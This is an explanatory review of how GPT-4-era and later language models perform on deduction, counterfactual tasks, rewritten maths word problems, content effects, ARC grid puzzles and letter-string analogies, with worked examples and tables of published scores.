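# Abstract reasoning, multi-step inference and scientific hypothesis testing in GPT-4-era language models

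## What are GPT-4-era models, and what kinds of reasoning are at issue?

A large language model is a computer program that can answer questions, write code or carry on a conversation by continuing text. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, did this well enough to start a dispute over whether it could reason. GPT-4 and the models that followed it over the next eighteen months were mostly sound on short, familiar inferences. They often went wrong when the rule was new, when a solution took many steps, or when they had to test a hypothesis against evidence. Some of these failures come from the way the programs work, and some have since disappeared.

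### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, short units such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. In training, developers adjust the model's weights to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in an enormous body of writing.

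A forward pass is one run through all the network's layers, and it produces one token. The number of layers is fixed, which limits the computation that can go into each token, however hard the question is. Researchers use the term latent reasoning for inference that happens entirely inside the network, with no intermediate steps written down.

A model can get around the limit on how much it computes in a single forward pass by writing out a series of intermediate steps before its final answer. This series is called a chain of thought, and each step becomes part of the input to every later forward pass. GPT-4 could do this, and often did it without being asked, but OpenAI had not trained it to do so at length.

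A reasoning model is trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems with checkable answers. It writes many attempts at each problem, and the training makes the kind of writing that ended in a right answer more probable. The trained model writes a long chain of thought before answering, in which it can go back and correct itself. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, models without this training usually solved under 30% of the problems, while early reasoning models solved 50 to 80%, at ten or more times the cost. Long chains of thought can also fail in their own ways, which the training reduces but does not eliminate.

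An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, reads the result and decides what to do next. The software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory is called a scaffold. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known series of abstract puzzles, calls it a harness. Changing the scaffold can change a score substantially. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100.0% on the puzzle set ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures reproduced in thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Strictly speaking, such scores measure the model and scaffold together.

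### Which results are history

A GPT-4-era model is a language model released between March 2023 and September 2024 that was not trained to reason at length before answering. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini 1.5. The era ends with OpenAI's release of the reasoning model o1-preview, although OpenAI released one more large model of the older kind, GPT-4.5, in February 2025 and said it would be the last of that kind.

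By December 2026, the strongest models are several generations newer than GPT-4. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November. Which of them is best depends on the measure and the model's setting. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs many tests and combines the results into an index, ranked Astra second at its release. thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 leads that index only at its maximum setting and is level with its rivals one setting lower. On a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, Astra and Fable are tied.

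These models are all very different from GPT-4. TecAdmin notes that users cannot switch off reasoning in Fable 5.2, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that when OpenAI compared Astra with Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, the two ran at different levels of reasoning effort. A comparison between GPT-4 and a model of late 2026 therefore mixes at least two changes, a better network and much more text generated before the answer. Only a later experiment can show whether a 2023 result on GPT-4 still holds for newer models.

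### Kinds of inference

Reasoning is, roughly, drawing conclusions from given information and justifying them. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) describes the conventional division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction.

In deduction, the conclusion must be true if all the premises are true. If the museum shuts on Mondays and today is Monday, the museum is shut today. Induction makes a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, and often moves from particular observations to a general claim or a prediction about the next case. The bus has been late every Monday for two months, so it will probably be late next Monday. Abduction is inference to the best explanation. In Arkoudas's example, someone comes home early, sees a plumber's van in the neighbours' driveway and concludes that the neighbours are having plumbing work done. This could be wrong, because the neighbours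 may have bought the van or have a friend who is a plumber.

Deduction is much the easiest of these kinds of reasoning to grade, because a conclusion either follows from its premises or doesn't. Arkoudas concedes that induction and abduction have no rigorous definition and that there is no settled way to measure the quality of an explanation, so he tested only deduction. This is sensible, but it leaves out most of what a scientist does when looking for a hypothesis.

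Researchers also sort the problems they give language models by what makes them hard, using the terms basic inference, abstract reasoning and multi-step inference. The example of a clerk who reverses the order of every list he receives can illustrate all three.

*Basic inference* is drawing a conclusion from stated premises in one or a few steps of a familiar form. For example, a model is given the clerk's rule and must say what he hands back when he receives A, B, C. Applying the rule once gives the answer, C, B, A.

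*Abstract reasoning* is finding a rule in a few examples and applying it to cases that look different. Suppose the question no longer states the clerk's rule but gives two examples: he received A, B, C and handed back C, B, A, and he received 7, 4, 9, 2 and handed back 2, 9, 4, 7. What will he do with a circle, a square, a star and a triangle? Applying the rule is no harder than before, but the solver has to find it first. The first example fits both "reverse the order" and "swap the first and last items", and the solver needs the second example to rule out the swap.

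*Multi-step inference* is reaching a conclusion through several steps, each of which uses the result of an earlier one. In one example question, a clerk reverses a list, crosses off the first item, and repeats both operations on what is left. He starts with A, B, C, D, E and does three rounds. The first round leaves D, C, B, A, the second B, C, D, and the third C, B. Each round is easy, but a mistake in the first carries through to the other two.

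Real problems mix these kinds of reasoning, but it is still useful to distinguish them. A model that fails on the shapes has a different fault from one that loses track in the second round, and a single score for "reasoning" would hide that difference.

### The cycle of science

Hypothesis testing draws on all of the kinds of reasoning above. It is roughly a cycle of proposing a hypothesis, deriving a prediction from it, choosing a test, and revising the hypothesis in light of the result. The plumber's van can serve as an example.

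Proposing that the neighbours are having plumbing work done is abduction. From that proposal and some background knowledge, we can deduce that the van will be gone by night. We then choose a test. Looking out of the window again in five minutes is a bad one, because the van will still be there on every explanation being considered. Looking out at six the next morning is much better, because a van that the neighbours have bought will be in the driveway and a working plumber's almost certainly won't. If the van is there at six, the last step is to give up the first explanation, or at least trust it less.

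Probability theory makes the point about tests exact. For a hypothesis H, a rival R and an observation E,

P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)].

The last fraction measures how strongly the observation favours H over R. For the look after five minutes it is close to 1, so the odds barely change, though people tend to find it satisfying to see the van where H predicts. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence that supports a hypothesis one already holds, and it distorts both the choice of tests and the revision of hypotheses afterwards. A reasoner could be excellent at proposing hypotheses but very bad at testing and revising them.

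### The dispute of 2023

Two papers from 2023 represent the extremes of the early debate over GPT-4's reasoning. In March, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, on an early version of GPT-4. Their evidence was a large collection of demonstrations in which they gave the model tasks from many fields and judged its responses. They reported broad ability but a weakness in planning ahead. In August, Arkoudas concluded in a paper that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

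Arkoudas thought GPT-4 was a great improvement on its predecessor, and he had written earlier that year that systems of this kind build genuine abstractions. He considered it an empirical question whether a given system reasons about as well as a trained engineer, to be answered by questioning the system. He didn't think theory could settle it, because although provably no algorithm, and so no language model, can solve every reasoning problem, no human can either.

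He did so with 21 problems. He made up most of them and altered the rest, such as a well-known selection puzzle from psychology, to make them harder to recognise. By his account, GPT-4 solved none. In one problem, five blocks are stacked, the second from the top is green, and the fourth is not. The task is to determine whether it follows that a green block sits directly on a block that is not green.

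A green block must rest directly on one that is not green. The premises do not give the third block's colour, but the conclusion holds either way. If the third block is green, it rests on the fourth, which is not green. If it is not green, the second block, which is green, rests on it.

GPT-4 replied that the premises did not settle the question and described two possible stacks in support. It said the conclusion held in one but failed in the other, where every block but the fourth was green. The conclusion holds in that stack too, because the green third block sits on the fourth. When Arkoudas pointed this out, GPT-4 agreed and said the conclusion was now proven, but it had checked only two of the eight stacks the premises allow. Its first answer was also inconsistent, because a real exception would have refuted the conclusion rather than left it unsettled.

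Other failures were more basic. Arkoudas told GPT-4 a patient's heart rate at 9 a.m. and her blood pressure at 7 p.m., said that she died at 11 p.m., and asked whether she was alive at noon. GPT-4 replied that it was impossible to say for certain. It was also asked how many subsets of a list of even numbers add up to 37. The answer is none, because even numbers always add up to an even number, but GPT-4 answered four and listed subsets containing numbers that were not on the list.

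Arkoudas had two good reasons for working by hand. The first was contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. OpenAI checked for it by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question, a method that would miss a reworded copy. The second was that most large tests are multiple-choice, so a model can pick the right option because of an accidental pattern in the wording. Without a transcript, a grader of the stack-of-blocks problem would have seen only GPT-4's final claim that the conclusion was proven, and would have marked it correct.

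The method could not measure how often GPT-4 succeeds, because each result shows only that success or failure is possible. Arkoudas chose the 21 problems himself, and it is hard to say what population of problems they would represent. Had they been a random sample from a definite population, 21 failures would put GPT-4's success rate on that population below about 13%, with 95% confidence. Arkoudas also warned that GPT-4 could give a different answer to the same prompt on another day, though he found that the errors tended to recur. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* has the same limitation, since the successes it reports are also on hand-picked problems.

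The listed failures also vary in how much they reveal about reasoning. One item asked GPT-4 to multiply two four-digit numbers, and it gave a wrong product without showing any working, which may reflect the limits of a few forward passes more than poor logic. Another asked it to count 27 negation signs in a row, which is hard for a model that receives text in tokens, each perhaps containing several signs, however well it understands negation. The failures on the patient and the stack of blocks are harder to explain this way.

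The underlying disagreement was about how to interpret errors. Arkoudas argued that a person who made these mistakes, and kept making them under questioning, would lack basic concepts such as entailment, and that any number of good answers elsewhere would only make him suspect memorisation. Someone who disagreed could just as easily treat the good answers as evidence of real ability and the mistakes as lapses. More examples won't settle the dispute if each side discounts the other's in advance. Arkoudas described the alternative as a large new set of problems that was original, diverse and of uniformly high quality. He thought it would be very hard to build, and he doubted that a few scores on it would be very informative.

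## How can a test tell abstract reasoning from the recall of familiar patterns?

A correct answer is weak evidence of how a model reached it. A model asked for 27 + 62 might add the digits, carrying where necessary, or the sum might have appeared so often in its training data that 89 is the most probable continuation. A correct answer is almost certain either way, so it barely changes the odds between the two explanations, and a thousand more sums of the same sort wouldn't help much.

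Contamination makes recall even more likely. Writing new questions avoids this problem, but a model that has never seen them may still have learned a narrow procedure that works only for questions of that type. Researchers therefore need cases where recall and reasoning would probably lead to different answers. They have looked for such cases by changing the rules of familiar tasks, rewriting well-known questions and varying how believable the content is. Some have also examined the network itself.

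### Changing the rules of a familiar task

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one convention changed, so that memorised answers no longer fit. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents eleven of them. It treats a task as a function f_w that maps inputs to outputs, where w is the set of conventions. An ordinary test varies the input and keeps w at its usual value. The counterfactual tasks change w but keep the method of solution the same, so a model that has learned the general method should do about as well as on the ordinary version.

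Their simplest case is addition in another number base. In base 10, 7 + 2 is 9 and 2 + 6 is 8, so 27 + 62 = 89. Addition in base 9 works the same way, except that the digits stop at 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. Here 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the answer is 100. (In base 10, this sum is 25 + 56 = 81.)

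When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to think step by step, it got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. Its scores also fell on the other tasks, though by very different amounts.

| Task | Changed convention | Familiar version (%) | Changed version (%) | Comprehension check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out a program's output | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
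| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | Compass directions turn by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Deductive logic | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

(Guessing would score 50% on the chess question.)

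The comprehension checks test whether GPT-4 had ignored or misunderstood the new convention. For base 9, it had to give the number that comes after a given one, which requires knowing when to carry but no addition. It was right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the fall to 38.6%. Anthropic's Claude v1.3, by contrast, passed this check only 47.5% of the time, so its score of 0.9% on the sums is weak evidence that it couldn't add.

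A more serious objection is that a drop in score may mean the model is less competent with an unfamiliar convention, as people are too. Someone who had never used base 9 would make mistakes in it, but we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't add. Wu and colleagues reply that people might do worse under time pressure but could adapt if they had ample time to reason and revise. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis and give no human scores on these tasks. A human baseline would show how large a drop to expect from unfamiliarity alone. If people with pencil and paper lost five points in base 9, GPT-4's loss of sixty would need some other explanation, but if they lost forty, GPT-4's loss would be much weaker evidence that it relies on familiar patterns.

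Even without human scores, GPT-4's pattern of errors suggests some recall. It scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which are more common in writing about computers, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11, which are closest to base 10. Someone who understood carrying and only lacked practice would have little reason to find base 16 the easiest of the four, since it has six more digits than base 10.

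On the other hand, GPT-4 improved a great deal when Wu and colleagues showed it worked examples. Its base-9 score rose to 48.1% with one example, 79.7% with four and 88.4% with sixteen. They stress that a gap remained, since GPT-4 scored 99.9% in base 10 with sixteen examples. The improvement seems to me at least as important as the gap, because sixteen examples are only a small fraction of the several thousand possible sums.

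A model that could only recite base-10 sums could not have done this well from so few examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

This weakness may also have faded quite early. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-mini solved every number puzzle in an experiment that varied the number base. The puzzles differ from Wu and colleagues' sums, so the comparison is loose.

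Counterfactual tasks also don't test whether a model can find a rule, because the new rule is given in the question and the model only has to apply it. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) makes the related criticism that a base-9 sum cannot test abduction because it contains no hidden quantity to infer. On school maths problems that did require inferring a hidden quantity, GPT-4o scored 68.6%, compared with 93.1% on problems where it only had to work out the effect of a change. Other researchers have made counterfactual versions of letter-string analogies by altering the alphabet, and of planning problems by renaming the actions.

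### Rewriting well-known questions

A gentler method keeps the rules and changes the questions. GSM8K is a set of over 8,000 school maths problems that need only the four basic operations, and it is so popular that contamination is likely. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 new versions of each. They also made a set in which each question has an extra clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, four of which appear here.

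| Model | Type | Original questions (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Irrelevant clause added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Small GPT-4-era model | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | Large GPT-4-era model | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | Early reasoning model | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | Early reasoning model | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took both kinds of drop as support for their hypothesis that these models replicate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. The evidence from new names and numbers is weak, because GPT-4o lost a tenth of a point and the larger drops in other models are hard to distinguish from chance.

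Each original score is imprecise because it rests on only 100 questions. For a score of 95 out of 100, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the original score as exact, and found significant changes for most models. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), treated both scores as estimates. They found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. They also found weak evidence of a general decline when they analysed groups of models together. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, though they don't think significance tests matter much to their argument.

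They also found it striking how much scores varied from one set of 100 questions to the next. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the model's true success rate and N is the number of questions. For a model that gets 80% right, that is four percentage points. A gap of about 12 points between the best and worst of 50 sets, which they report for Gemma2-9B, is therefore unremarkable.

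The new numbers were also larger. In one template, a total that was originally 62 could be anything from 100 to 500, and models make more arithmetic errors with longer numbers even when they set up the problem correctly. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and analysed the results with a statistical method that accounts for some questions being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change, but in four of them the change disappeared after accounting for the size of the numbers. Only two models had results for which they could find no explanation except learned patterns. All 20 were fairly small models with public weights, so the result may not apply to models like GPT-4o.

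The analysis in ICLR Blogposts found, however, that all 25 models did significantly worse when a question included an irrelevant clause. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

That may be a reasonable reading of an odd question, since people usually mention things for a reason and a solver could guess that the small kiwis weren't supposed to count. A forum post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), tested this. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and passed only 117 of 945. On the full set, GPT-4o and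 two newer models lost about as much accuracy as the models in the original study. On the 117, they lost between zero and two points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

This is good evidence that ambiguity matters, but the filter is somewhat circular because a language model decided which clauses a language model might reasonably take into account. The clauses it passed may just be the easiest to ignore. A second model passed 36% of the clauses, compared with the first model's 12%, so the two often disagreed about which clauses should pass. The drop disappeared with the second model's selection too.

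Some errors can't be blamed on ambiguity. In another question from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the model must calculate what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year.

Later experiments use tighter controls. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares irrelevant clauses with neutral filler of the same length. When models wrote out their reasoning, filler with a number lowered scores by about five points, roughly half as much as an irrelevant clause did, and filler without digits had no measurable effect. So the harm comes from the stray number rather than the extra length, and it is greater when the number seems to have a role in the story. *How Is LLM Reasoning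 Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) describes problems generated from graphs showing which quantities depend on which others, so that the problem's structure determines what is irrelevant. Errors still rose as distractors were added, and rose faster in problems with more steps.

Distractors often affect reasoning models much less, but not always. In *QMFOL* (2026), adding 20 distractors to logic problems lowered GPT-5.4's score from 68.1% to 54.7% with reasoning switched off, but only from 98.1% to 96.4% at a high reasoning setting. The underlying model is the same, so the written reasoning probably caused the difference. But *DAGGER* (2026) reports that smaller reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 points when distractors were added to maths problems, while writing about five times as much text as ordinary models.

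### Believable and unbelievable content

Whether an argument is valid depends on its form. "All dogs breathe air, all mammals breathe air, so all dogs are mammals" is an invalid argument with a true conclusion. Replacing "mammals" with "birds" keeps the form but makes the fault obvious. People reason more accurately when the content of a problem supports the logically correct answer, which psychologists call a content effect.

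In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. They gave models and people three kinds of problem: deciding whether one statement follows from another, judging syllogisms like the one about dogs, and the Wason selection task.

The psychologist Peter Wason's selection task is a card puzzle about a conditional rule. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show E, T, 6 and 9. The solver has to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side.

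The answer is E and 9. Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so we need to look behind the vowel and the odd number. Many people choose E and 6, but nothing behind the 6 could break the rule. They do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18 and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, although the logic is the same.

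Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues found that models, like people, answered all three kinds of problem more accurately when the content supported the right inference. Those models were older than GPT-4, but Wu and colleagues later found a similar effect in GPT-4, whose score on logic problems fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when they rewrote the premises to contradict common sense. All the models Wu's team tested also did better when the correct answer matched whether the conclusion was true in the real world.

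A system that attended only to logical form would show no content effect, so these results count against the idea that the models do purely formal deduction. People also show content effects, so the results don't count against reasoning in a broader sense unless we conclude that people can't reason either. A human baseline is most useful here because without it we might mistake the models' errors for proof of mere pattern matching.

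Models and people can make similar errors for different reasons. Models learn from text that people wrote, including their mistakes. The selection task is also common in textbooks, often printed with its solution and the beer version, so a model could do well on it, or reproduce the usual human pattern, because the task was in its training data. With this in mind, Arkoudas altered the puzzle before giving it to GPT-4.

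### Looking inside the network

All the evidence so far comes from models' answers, but when a model's weights are public, researchers can also study the computation that produces those answers. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines this computation in Llama3-70B, an open GPT-4-era model, on problems where it had to find an abstract rule and continue a sequence.

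Suppose a model receives "lamp, frog, lamp", then "coin, tree, coin", then "shoe, moon", and must supply the next word. The answer is "shoe", because the third word repeats the first in an A, B, A pattern. Yang and colleagues found three computations, each carried out by a different group of attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" convert words into variables according to how the words relate to each other. "Shoe" becomes A and "moon" becomes B.
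2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" work out which variable comes next from the pattern in the earlier examples. Here it is A.
3. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" look up the word that A stands for in the current sequence and produce "shoe".

To show that a component does such a job, researchers generally have to intervene by copying its activity from one run of the model into another and seeing how the answer changes. For example, they might copy the activity of an induction head from a run where the rule is A, B, B. If the head handles variables, the answer should switch from "shoe" to "moon", even if neither word appeared in the other run. A head that only stored word sequences would not cause this switch.

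This is more direct evidence of abstraction than any test score, and it weakens the claim that a network trained to predict text can only match surface patterns. But it covers only one model and simple rules. A mechanism that handles the pattern A, B, A might not be used when the model adds in base 9 or solves a word problem about kiwis. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers never had for GPT-4.

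A follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), describes small networks trained from scratch on a similar task. Those trained with few words and few rules first solved it with a shortcut based on simple statistics, and developed the symbolic mechanisms only after further training. Someone who saw only their correct answers might not have noticed the change.

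### What a convincing test needs

- **Wrong answers that reveal their cause.** In base 9, a reply of 89 to 27 + 62 must come from another base, since 9 isn't a digit there. A reply of 80 suggests a forgotten carry.
- **A comprehension check** on the changed convention, which the model passes nearly every time.
- **People doing the same task**, with enough time to work it out and the same instructions.
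- **Human judges who agree on the answer** before any model sees the question, particularly if the question contains irrelevant material.
- **Many different problems.** Fifty versions of one question are not fifty independent questions, and the analysis has to allow for that.
- **Public templates**, so that others can repeat the test with fresh questions that no model has trained on.

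## Can the models find an abstract rule from a few examples?

In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of simple grid puzzles on which people scored 91%. By late 2026, the best models solved more than 90% of much harder puzzles in the same format. Both results also depend on whether the solver reads the examples correctly and applies the rule without error, so neither measures rule-finding alone.

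### How an ARC puzzle works

The best-known test of this kind is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later called ARC-AGI-1), a set of 1,000 puzzles that François Chollet made by hand and introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

This is a very small puzzle in the same style, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

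```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Before    0 3 0         2 0 0         7 0 1
          0 0 0         0 0 4         0 0 6
          5 0 0         2 0 0         0 8 0

After     0 0 0         0 0 0         ? ? ?
          0 0 0         2 0 0         ? ? ?
          5 3 0         2 0 4         ? ? ?
```

A rule that fits both examples is that coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom row or land on another coloured cell. In the first example, the 3 drops from the top row to the bottom and the 5 stays where it is. In the second, the two 2s in the left column end up stacked, which rules out the simpler rule that every coloured cell moves to the bottom row. In the test grid, the 7 and the 6 fall to the bottom row beside the 8, and the 1 lands on the 6, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 0 0 1 and 7 8 6. None of the test colours appears in the examples, so a rule about particular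 colours would not help.

ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, explain that the puzzles draw only on knowledge some psychologists believe is innate, such as objects, number and basic geometry. Chollet left out language and other learned symbols so that memorised text would help as little as possible.

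He also kept 200 of the puzzles hidden. The program that won a 2020 competition searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations and solved 21% of the hidden puzzles used in the final test. In the first studies of language models, the best scores on text versions of ARC were usually around 10 to 12%. People scored 84% in one small study, though each study used a different selection of puzzles.

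### GPT-4 and people on easier puzzles

A low score on ARC is hard to interpret because many of the puzzles are difficult for people too. A correct answer is also limited evidence, since someone who solves one puzzle about the inside of a shape may not understand "inside" in general. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell therefore built ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles with 30 variations on each of 16 concepts. People recruited online got 91% right, while GPT-4 got 25% at best.

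This comparison may have been unfair to GPT-4 because its prompt was very short and may not have explained the task, and because it received rows of numbers while people saw pictures. Mitchell and colleagues tested both objections.

They first wrote a longer prompt with detailed instructions and a solved example. They allowed GPT-4 three guesses, as people had, and told it after each wrong answer to try again. Its score rose to 33%. With the short prompt, it had scored 19% or 25%, depending on how much randomness was used in picking tokens. Results from the short prompt had clearly understated GPT-4's ability, but the remaining 58-point gap with people is far too large to be chance. GPT-4 was also well behind the specialised search program that won the 2020 competition, which scored 52%.

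GPT-4's results varied a lot by concept. It solved about 60% of the puzzles about the top and bottom of a flat picture but only 13% of those that required extracting an object. People's lowest score on any concept was 83%. With only 30 puzzles per concept, the smaller differences between GPT-4's scores mean little, but the gap between about 60% and 13% is too large to dismiss.

To test the second objection, Mitchell and colleagues gave pictures to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They used only the 48 simplest puzzles, which had served as attention checks in the human study.

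| Solver | Form of the puzzle | Correct on the 48 simplest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Pictures | 95 |
| GPT-4 | Text | 65–69 |
| GPT-4V, no solved example | Pictures | 25 |
| GPT-4V, one solved example | Pictures | 23 |

Results were much worse when the puzzles were shown as pictures. This is weak evidence about abstraction because GPT-4V could not reliably copy a grid from an image into text, and a model that can't see the puzzle properly will fail however good it is at finding rules. Mitchell and colleagues had to accept a description of the finished grid in words, and some of the wrong descriptions included details from the solved example. They also counted an answer as a failure if the rule was correct but the grid was badly described, and as a success if the grid was correct but the rule was wrong.

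The text result is more informative. GPT-4 could handle many of the concepts in their simplest form, but its score halved on the full set, where the same concepts appeared in less obvious ways. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that it had not formed robust abstractions, which seems a fair description of its behaviour. The cause is less certain. Text scatters the cells of a column through a long string of numbers, so it is hard even to see that an object has moved down. People would probably also do worse with numbers than with pictures, but the study has no human scores for the text version.

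### A wider set of tests

*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023) tests for abstract rules with a broader set of problems than grids. Its benchmark combines existing datasets and converts the visual ones into text or lists of numbers. In one list problem, the rule swaps the first two items with the next two, so 4, 7, 1, 9, 3 becomes 1, 9, 4, 7, 3. The model sees several lists alongside their transformed versions and has to transform a new list.

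| Test | What the solver must work out | GPT-4 (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, as text | How a grid changes | 11.9 | – |
| List functions | How a list changes | 51.4 | – |
| Pointers | Which item a pointer selects, and what happens to it | 17.7 | – |
| Shape sequences, open answer | Which shape comes next | 41.0 | – |
| Shape sequences, eight options | Which shape comes next | 69.7 | 12.5 |
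| Lights, described in words | Which objects switch on a light | 27.2 | 33 |
| Lights, coded as numbers | Which objects switch on a light | 51.2 | 33 |

The format made a large difference on the light problems. GPT-4 scored below chance when the scenes were in words, and nearly twice as high when they were in numbers. A model can score below chance if it sometimes gives an answer that isn't among the options. The underlying rule was the same in both versions, so a failure to understand it can't account for the difference.

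The shape sequences were easier when the models could choose from a set of options. Someone who knows only part of the rule can often rule out most of the options, but needs the whole rule to write the answer unaided. The sequences are based on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test, and Gendron and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did relatively well on them because its training data included related material.

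They concluded that language models could not yet do sound abstract reasoning. GPT-4 was the best model they tested overall, but it still failed most problems on most of the open-ended tests. However, in those tests they asked for the answer directly, without intermediate steps, so GPT-4 had to find the rule and start applying it within very few forward passes. This is a severe restriction, because people solve such problems by trying one idea after another.

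### The dispute over letter strings

Letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularized as a way to study analogy, are simple enough to avoid some of these complications. For example, if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to?

Most people would say *i j k m*, because the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet. The answer *i j k e* also fits the example if the rule is that the last letter becomes *e*, but few people find it as natural. Logic can't prove that the common answer is right, so the test measures whether a solver picks the rule that people pick.

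*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, on puzzles like this, along with number matrices, word analogies and stories. GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of them. The paper concluded that language models had developed an ability to reason by analogy without being trained for it.

The obvious worry is that the alphabet is one of the most familiar sequences in the training data. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore reordered it. Suppose *m* and *w* swap places:

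```
a b c d e f g h i j k l w n o p q r s t u v m x y z
```

In this version of the puzzle, *a b c d* still changes to *a b c e*, but the letter after *l* is now *w*, so *i j k l* should change to *i j k w*. A solver that relies on the ordinary alphabet will answer *i j k m*.

Lewis and Mitchell told both people and models the new order of the letters. People's accuracy stayed high, but that of GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell considerably as more letters changed position. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models' skill at analogy was much less general than people's.

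Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied later that year in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They argued that a reordered alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because a solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models of the time were poor at counting through lists. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions, its accuracy returned to about the human level.

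Lewis and Mitchell's controls provide a good answer to this reply. They had asked the models which letter came just before or after a given one in the new order, and GPT-4 was usually right, which makes it less likely that it simply misunderstood the new alphabet. However, looking up one letter is easier than comparing the positions of several while also searching for a rule, so GPT-4 may still have had trouble with positions in the full puzzle.

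The experiment with code shows that GPT-4's failures on reordered alphabets don't prove that it missed the analogy. If it had been unable to see that "one place along" was the relevant relation, a table of letter positions would not have been enough for it to solve the problems.

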